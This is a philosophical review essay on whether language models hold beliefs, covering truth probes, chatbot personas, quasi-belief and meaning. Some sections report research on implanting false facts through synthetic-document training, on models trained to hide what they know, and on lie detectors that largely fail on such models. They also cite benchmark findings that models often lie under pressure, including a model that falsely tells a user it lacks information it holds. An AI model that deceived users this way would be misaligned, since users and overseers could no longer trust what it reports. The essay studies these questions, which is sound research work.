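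Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A driver who thinks there is enough petrol for the trip might still fill up before crossing a desert. To find out whether someone believes something or merely accepts it, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what they do. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences varies neither the evidence nor the stakes.

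Friedman and Duede make a fair criticism of most existing probes, but researchers could read a probe while varying the stakes. Smolin and Wilder's experiment already does some of what Friedman and Duede ask for. It kept the evidence about a patient the same while changing how bad a mistake would be, and for the best models one number still predicted the decisions. Predicting them this way should have been much harder if a model's view of the patient had shifted with the stakes. The result is evidence for belief over acceptance, at least where the stakes are imaginary.

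### Implanting a false fact

Cakes usually bake at about 350°F (177°C). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents in which the usual temperature was 450°F (232°C) and looked at how far the change spread. This is a good test because almost nothing in the model's original training data could have taught it the falsehood.

The researchers had another model write about 40,000 documents of many kinds, including articles and textbooks, that took the false claim for granted. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained a large Llama model on the mixture. They did this separately for 24 false claims and compared the results with those from stating the claim persuasively in the prompt and from editing the part of the network that links the subject to the original answer.

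They then set tasks where the fact mattered but was not mentioned. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Both the trained and the prompted models often acted on the false facts, but the edited models rarely did.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, but trained models usually kept it, and some argued for it. The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

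The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. It is hard to say what this model believes about gravity, but the model seems to fit a view Friedman and Duede mention, that a person's beliefs can come in fragments, with different ones guiding different tasks.

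Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes. For all but the most implausible facts, standard probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A probe trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods could still detect most of them. That probe may have been detecting wording rather than disbelief, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

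Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe whatever was written in a labelled slot in its prompt. They trained a small model on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot each time. Then they tested it on new facts, counting a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Under pressure from the user, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained on a single fact using Slocum and colleagues' method.

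When Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot, most scores rose. But a model could learn not to mention its source without believing anything new, and they acknowledge that this makes the scores harder to trust. So they also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" could be read from the model's middle layers. These words showed up when the original model processed a false fact in the slot, but hardly at all in the trained model. That makes it less likely that the trained model was privately rejecting the fact. Still, its commitment lasts only as long as the slot contains the fact, so it looks more like the lawyer's acceptance than like a belief.

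### Predicting a belief and having one

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of their results and still deny that language models believe anything. A football team's rating is a single number that helps predict dozens of results, but no part of the team contains the rating. Similarly, a degree of belief might be something that observers calculate from a model's answers, with no corresponding state in the model.

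The sceptic could also point to a spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with whatever threshold the user types in. This spreadsheet would get a perfect score for consistency on the kidney cases, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. Unlike the spreadsheet, a language model can also handle werewolves and social science, and can understand an instruction it hasn't seen before. This flexibility is a good reason to take the model's case more seriously. It may be enough for an interpretationist, who thinks that having beliefs is just being well predicted as a rational agent.

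In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat good performance as evidence of an underlying ability, though further evidence can overturn that conclusion. A model may pass a test by using a superficial pattern, then fail when someone rewords the question. Smolin and Wilder's changes of framing partly guard against this, but looking inside the network would be a stronger check. An experimenter could search for an internal state that matches z and alter it. If all 16 outputs shifted together as the equation predicts, z would correspond to something in the model that affects its outputs, and would not just be a number the observer uses to describe them.

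Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for confusing what a system was trained to do with everything it does. Some sceptics reason this way when they think that no experiment is needed because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein draw the same distinction for people. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and as a result we came to track the truth about many things.

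Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models' output is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. If it isn't, a model might have something like the content and inner state of a belief without the desires that normally make a belief lead to action.

### When a false statement is a lie

Suppose a company trains a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that the model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might say so by reflex, with no view about the sky. The model would give the same answer in all three cases, but the remedy would differ. More facts could help a mistaken model, but a lying model already has them.

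Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention that someone accept it. They ask a model about a fact several times in a neutral way and take its consistent answer as its belief. They also give it a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they count the model as having no belief, and so as not lying. Of the 30 models they tested, none was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but were no more honest.

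This method depends on neutral answers revealing what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder's results support that assumption for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but less so for weaker ones. Ren and colleagues also built the intention to deceive into the situations they described and didn't check for it separately.

Some researchers define belief without referring to inner states. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Ward and colleagues count an agent as believing something if it acts as though it observes that the thing is true and would act differently if it observed that it was false. This is easy to test, because an experimenter can change the situation and see how the agent responds. But the definition is so lenient that even a thermostat counts as believing a room is cold, since it turns on the furnace and would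 turn it off if the room were warm. Any definition of lying that relies on this one needs other conditions to exclude simple machines.

This issue already affects research on lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so a detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem for implanted facts, because checking whether a model believes an implanted fact is no easier than checking any other belief.

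Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked what each model believed by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. They trained one model to assume that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine word endings and wrote in its reasoning that it did so because the user was a woman. When a user asked directly about their sex, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had this information but told the user that it had none. The belief also affected the translation, a task unrelated to the denial, so it is reasonable to call the denial a lie.

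Lie detectors that read internal activity or output probabilities were right about 81% to 85% of the time when researchers had told a model to lie. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. They couldn't easily avoid this, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

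Only some purposes require evidence about what a model believes. An auditor who wants to catch a model sabotaging code can look for the sabotage, and a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general might help. But a developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal that it knows about does need evidence about belief, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support such a claim with high confidence.

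## Who or what in a chatbot would hold the belief

A frog has one body and one history, so it is easy to identify what would hold its beliefs. This is harder for a chatbot because thousands of people can talk to the same language model at once, and the company that runs it can move a conversation to another computer or a different model between messages.

Suppose that Ana and Ben ask the same chatbot how to walk to the station. Ana pastes in a council notice saying that the Mill Lane bridge is closed, so the chatbot tells her so and sends her the long way round. Ben pastes in an older notice saying that the bridge is open, and the chatbot tells him so and sends him across. In each conversation, what the chatbot says about the bridge fits the notice and the directions it gives, as one would expect of a belief. But if a single thing holds both beliefs, they contradict each other and it is inconsistent.

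### The model, the computer or the conversation

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the things in a chatbot that might have a mind. An obvious candidate is the trained model, meaning the network's design and weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects it for three reasons: the model is an abstract function, which could exist without any computer running it; it doesn't change during a conversation; and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs fits it.

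These reasons are convincing for the belief about the bridge. The weights contain no information about the closure, and they don't change when Ana pastes in the notice. The reasons are less convincing for the belief that Paris is the capital of France, because that information is in the weights and affects almost every conversation in which it matters.

Another candidate is the computer that runs the model. But one chip can work on many conversations at once, including Ana's and Ben's, and either conversation can move between chips in New York, Texas and California.

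The remaining candidate is the conversation. Philosophers call a model running on a single conversation a virtual instance, whatever hardware it runs on. There are two virtual instances here, and they disagree as two people would if they had read different notices.

Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, the thread, which is a chain of processing steps. Each step receives the conversation so far and so has something like a memory of the earlier steps. Unlike a virtual instance, a thread can continue when the company switches models halfway through. Chalmers compares threads to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work and home. He leans towards theories of personal identity based on psychology rather than the body, which would favour counting each worker as two people.

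### What lasts from one message to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in a chatbot lasts through a conversation in the way users imagine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his example of a conversation whose steps take place in data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, who is not the same person as the last one however detailed the notes are.

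The essay answers with an argument from Chalmers about Amazon's shopping cart. The cart runs on computers around the world, but it is still one cart with your books in it. The essay also objects that two doctors have different brains and different recent experiences, while each step of a chatbot conversation uses the same weights and has no input except the text. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing persists, but it doesn't show that what persists has beliefs, since a shopping cart also persists and has none.

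Beckmann and Butlin have better evidence, because they look at what the network stores. As a transformer processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer saves numbers that the network can use later. By their count, when a large Llama model has read 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 separate links to them.

A language model carries forward some information that isn't in the text. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state corresponding to "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing the line, and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

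A different model couldn't use these saved numbers, since they only work with the weights that produced them. It would have to process the text again, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. If the conversation instead moves to another computer running the same model, that computer usually reprocesses the text too, but it reproduces almost exactly the same numbers.

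Their argument is stronger for plans than for beliefs like Ana's. A new model might lose the plan about the rabbit, but any competent model that reread the council's notice would take the bridge to be closed. Beckmann and Butlin could reply that this is a new belief with the same content, as when two people read the same notice. But someone who thinks having a belief is a matter of behaviour would see no reason to count two beliefs.

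Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, imagines two models taking turns to write one piece of a word at a time. He expects the answers to remain coherent, and concludes that a thread exists only at the level of single pieces of text. An interpretationist could instead count the pair as one believer, because we could predict what the pair writes by treating it as one.

### The characters a model plays

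Language models can write as a librarian, a ghost or a conspiracy theorist, so perhaps the believer is a character. Keeling and Street (2026) defend this idea against Birch, arguing that a character can be an entity with a mind that arises between the user and the model.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues, described by Beckmann and Butlin, suggests that some characters correspond to something definite inside the network. The researchers had three models answer questions as 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to roles like ghosts and demons. When a model was encouraged over a long conversation to dwell on its own experience, its activity drifted away from the assistant end, and it began to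 say that it was conscious. It stopped saying so when the researchers held its activity near the assistant end.

Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small test on a similar conversation. They left the text alone but altered the saved numbers for the chatbot's earlier replies by about 15%, in the direction of the assistant. Before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times. So the model's character depends partly on its own earlier activity, not just on the text.

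Here, a persona is a character that is stable enough to recognise again and has fairly coherent beliefs and values. One could say that a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation, or that the mind is whatever in the model produces that persona, wherever it appears. The table shows how the candidates differ.

| Who believes? | Ana and Ben get opposite answers | Ana's conversation switches to another model | The persona changes in Ben's conversation |
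|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One believer, which contradicts itself | A new believer | The same believer |
| The virtual instance | Two believers | A new believer | The same believer |
| The thread | Two believers | The same believer | The same believer |
| The persona in one conversation | Two believers | A new believer | A new believer |
| The persona throughout a model | One believer, which contradicts itself | A new believer | A new believer |

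The last column is awkward for both persona views. A new persona can use everything the network saved while the old one was active, so on those views it would be a new mind that began with someone else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally count him as one man who changed.

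Most role-playing also changes too little inside a model to create a new believer. Beckmann and Butlin report a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. These representations changed more in models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. So if Ben asks the chatbot to play a conspiracy theorist who insists that the council forged its notice, the chatbot probably still represents his bridge as open. If its internal representations changed too, there would be a better case that the conspiracy theorist believed what it said.

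There may be no single right holder for all these beliefs. The model seems the best candidate for the belief about Paris, and the conversation for the belief about the bridge. Perhaps nothing in the chatbot believes the forgery.

### Quasi-belief

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss these questions without first deciding whether chatbots believe anything. A system has a quasi-belief if, on a suitable method of interpretation, it can be interpreted as believing something on the basis of its behaviour. Interpretationists use this as a definition of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define his term and doesn't claim that they are right about belief.

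So we can say that Ana's thread quasi-believes that the bridge is closed and quasi-desires to get her to the station. That explains why it recommends the long way round, and lets us predict that it will tell her to leave earlier. We can accept this explanation whether or not we think chatbots have real beliefs.

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map and so quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Block's table of every conversation would have as many quasi-beliefs as a person.

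Congdon objects that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether a chatbot really believes anything. He adds that such terms apply to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which we could describe as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. He also thinks the concept has limited use if a single instruction, such as to play a villain, can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs.

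The word "quasi-belief" is meant to postpone the question of whether something is a real belief. It would do harm only if people used it to mean "not a real belief", which would settle the question without an argument. ELIZA is a fair example of how little the word requires, but it couldn't have used Ana's notice to plan a route, warn her about the time or answer a question about lorries. Quasi-beliefs differ in how much behaviour they explain, and researchers can measure this, as Smolin and Wilder did when they used one number to predict 13 decisions.

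The villain is less of a problem than it seems, because when a chatbot plays a villain at a user's request, a sensible interpreter would say that it quasi-believes the user wants a villain, not that it has come to approve of murder. The objection has more force when a conversation drifts into a new persona that nobody requested.

### How far to take the word "believes"

Murray Shanahan, of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, was an early critic of using words like "knows" and "believes" for language models. In 2022 he argued that a model on its own only predicts likely continuations of text. In his view, believing something in the full sense requires being able to check it against the world. He thought the words would fit better as models became parts of larger systems that could do this. For example, Ana's chatbot would be a better candidate for having beliefs if it could see the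 bridge through a camera.

Shanahan's later work focuses more on role-play. In 2023, he and his colleagues suggested that we can talk about a chatbot's beliefs and goals as we talk about those of a character, without taking the words literally. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he asked whether it could ever make sense to call such characters conscious. By 2025, according to Beckmann and Butlin, he was suggesting that a chatbot's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

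At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary descriptions of what it does and follow the connections between mental concepts. On their view, if a chatbot answers a question, it knows the answer and therefore believes it. Not every theory of desire requires pleasure, although some critics say a chatbot can't want anything because it feels none. Cappelen and Dever also deny that looking inside the network can show whether a model has mental states.

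Cappelen and Dever's argument depends heavily on that first step. A pocket calculator also "answers" sums, and few people infer that it knows arithmetic. It seems natural to explain why a chatbot's answers deserve more credit by pointing to how it produces them, as the experiments on the Othello network did. The argument also leaves the counting problem open. The chatbot answered both Ana and Ben, but it can't have known both that the bridge was closed and that it was open.

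In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) takes a middle position after considering two alternatives. On the "mindless machines" view, a chatbot only predicts text, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Shevlin replies that one system can have several correct descriptions. For example, we can describe how people sense temperature by what the sense is for, how it compares signals or which nerve cells it uses, and none of these descriptions makes the others wrong.

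Shevlin thinks the mindless machines view is right about some mental words, though, because whether they apply depends on *how* a system does something. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many of them can judge whether two shapes would match if one were rotated. Their success doesn't show that they have images, because having mental images means doing the task in a particular way. Shevlin calls such concepts deep. He thinks belief is shallower, so a system could have beliefs even if it worked very differently from a brain.

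The other alternative is the "mere roleplayers" view, on which talk of a chatbot's mind is a useful fiction. This view explains some strange claims well, such as Claude's statement, while running a small vending business for Anthropic, that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But a character on stage sounds angry because a real actor intends it to, and if nothing behind the chatbot's roles has any beliefs or aims, it is hard to explain how those roles take in new information and act on it so sensibly. The training text might explain this, but Shevlin thinks that explanation suits older, more erratic models better than current ones.

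He therefore suggests treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and perhaps little else. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Ana's chatbot does well at responding to evidence and at using what it has read in different tasks, whereas a chess computer can use its "beliefs" only in chess. The chatbot does badly on permanence, since it may keep nothing once the conversation ends, and it has no feelings about the bridge. This approach doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, but it shows which human expectations the chatbot would fail to meet.

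The philosopher L. A. Paul's taxonomy of knowledge, from January 2026, deals with the difference by giving machines a category of their own. This has the advantage that a machine doesn't have to count as a defective person. The taxonomy ranges from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells, to language models.

A separate category could explain the difference or only rename it, depending on the criterion for membership. If being a machine is enough, the thermostat belongs with the chatbot, although the chatbot has much less in common with a thermostat than with a person who has read the same notice. A category based on how a system learned something, or on what it can do with what it learned, would explain more, but it might also include people, since they too learn a great deal from text.

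### Do the chatbot's sentences mean anything?

So far, Ana's and Ben's chatbot conversations have both counted as making claims about a bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

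In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement is false, so "bat" must have meant the animal, as she intended. They think the meaning of every word depends on the speaker's intentions in this way, because any string of sounds or marks could mean anything in some possible language. The intentions don't have to be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

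They give several reasons to think that a language model has no such intentions. One is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. Another is that training teaches a model to predict pieces of text, so any beliefs it had would be about pieces of text.

The first reason is true only at the start of processing. Because a transformer's layers also draw on earlier words, "bat" can have a different encoding after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. The second reason looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The "rabbit" state also had some features of an intention, since it formed before the words and guided them. But intending to write the word "rabbit" isn't the same as intending to talk about rabbits, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still be right about meaning.

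Other philosophers deny that a speaker needs such specific intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a language model also got its words from people.

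Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the student must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, no longer using it to refer to the emperor. It isn't clear how much this example shows about a model that keeps using names as its sources did.

If chatbots produce meaningless text, we need to explain why people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the text to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. A reader can't help finding meaning in the trail, and with a chatbot it is often useful to pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a kind of make-believe. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that the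 words count as meaningless only if we treat one theory's requirements for speech as part of what speech is.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot told Ana and Ben nothing, and its two answers didn't contradict each other. But this doesn't show that chatbots have no beliefs, because their argument assumes that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions. A system could also believe something without being able to say it. Malcolm's dog may have believed that the cat was in the oak, although its bark was not a sentence about a cat.
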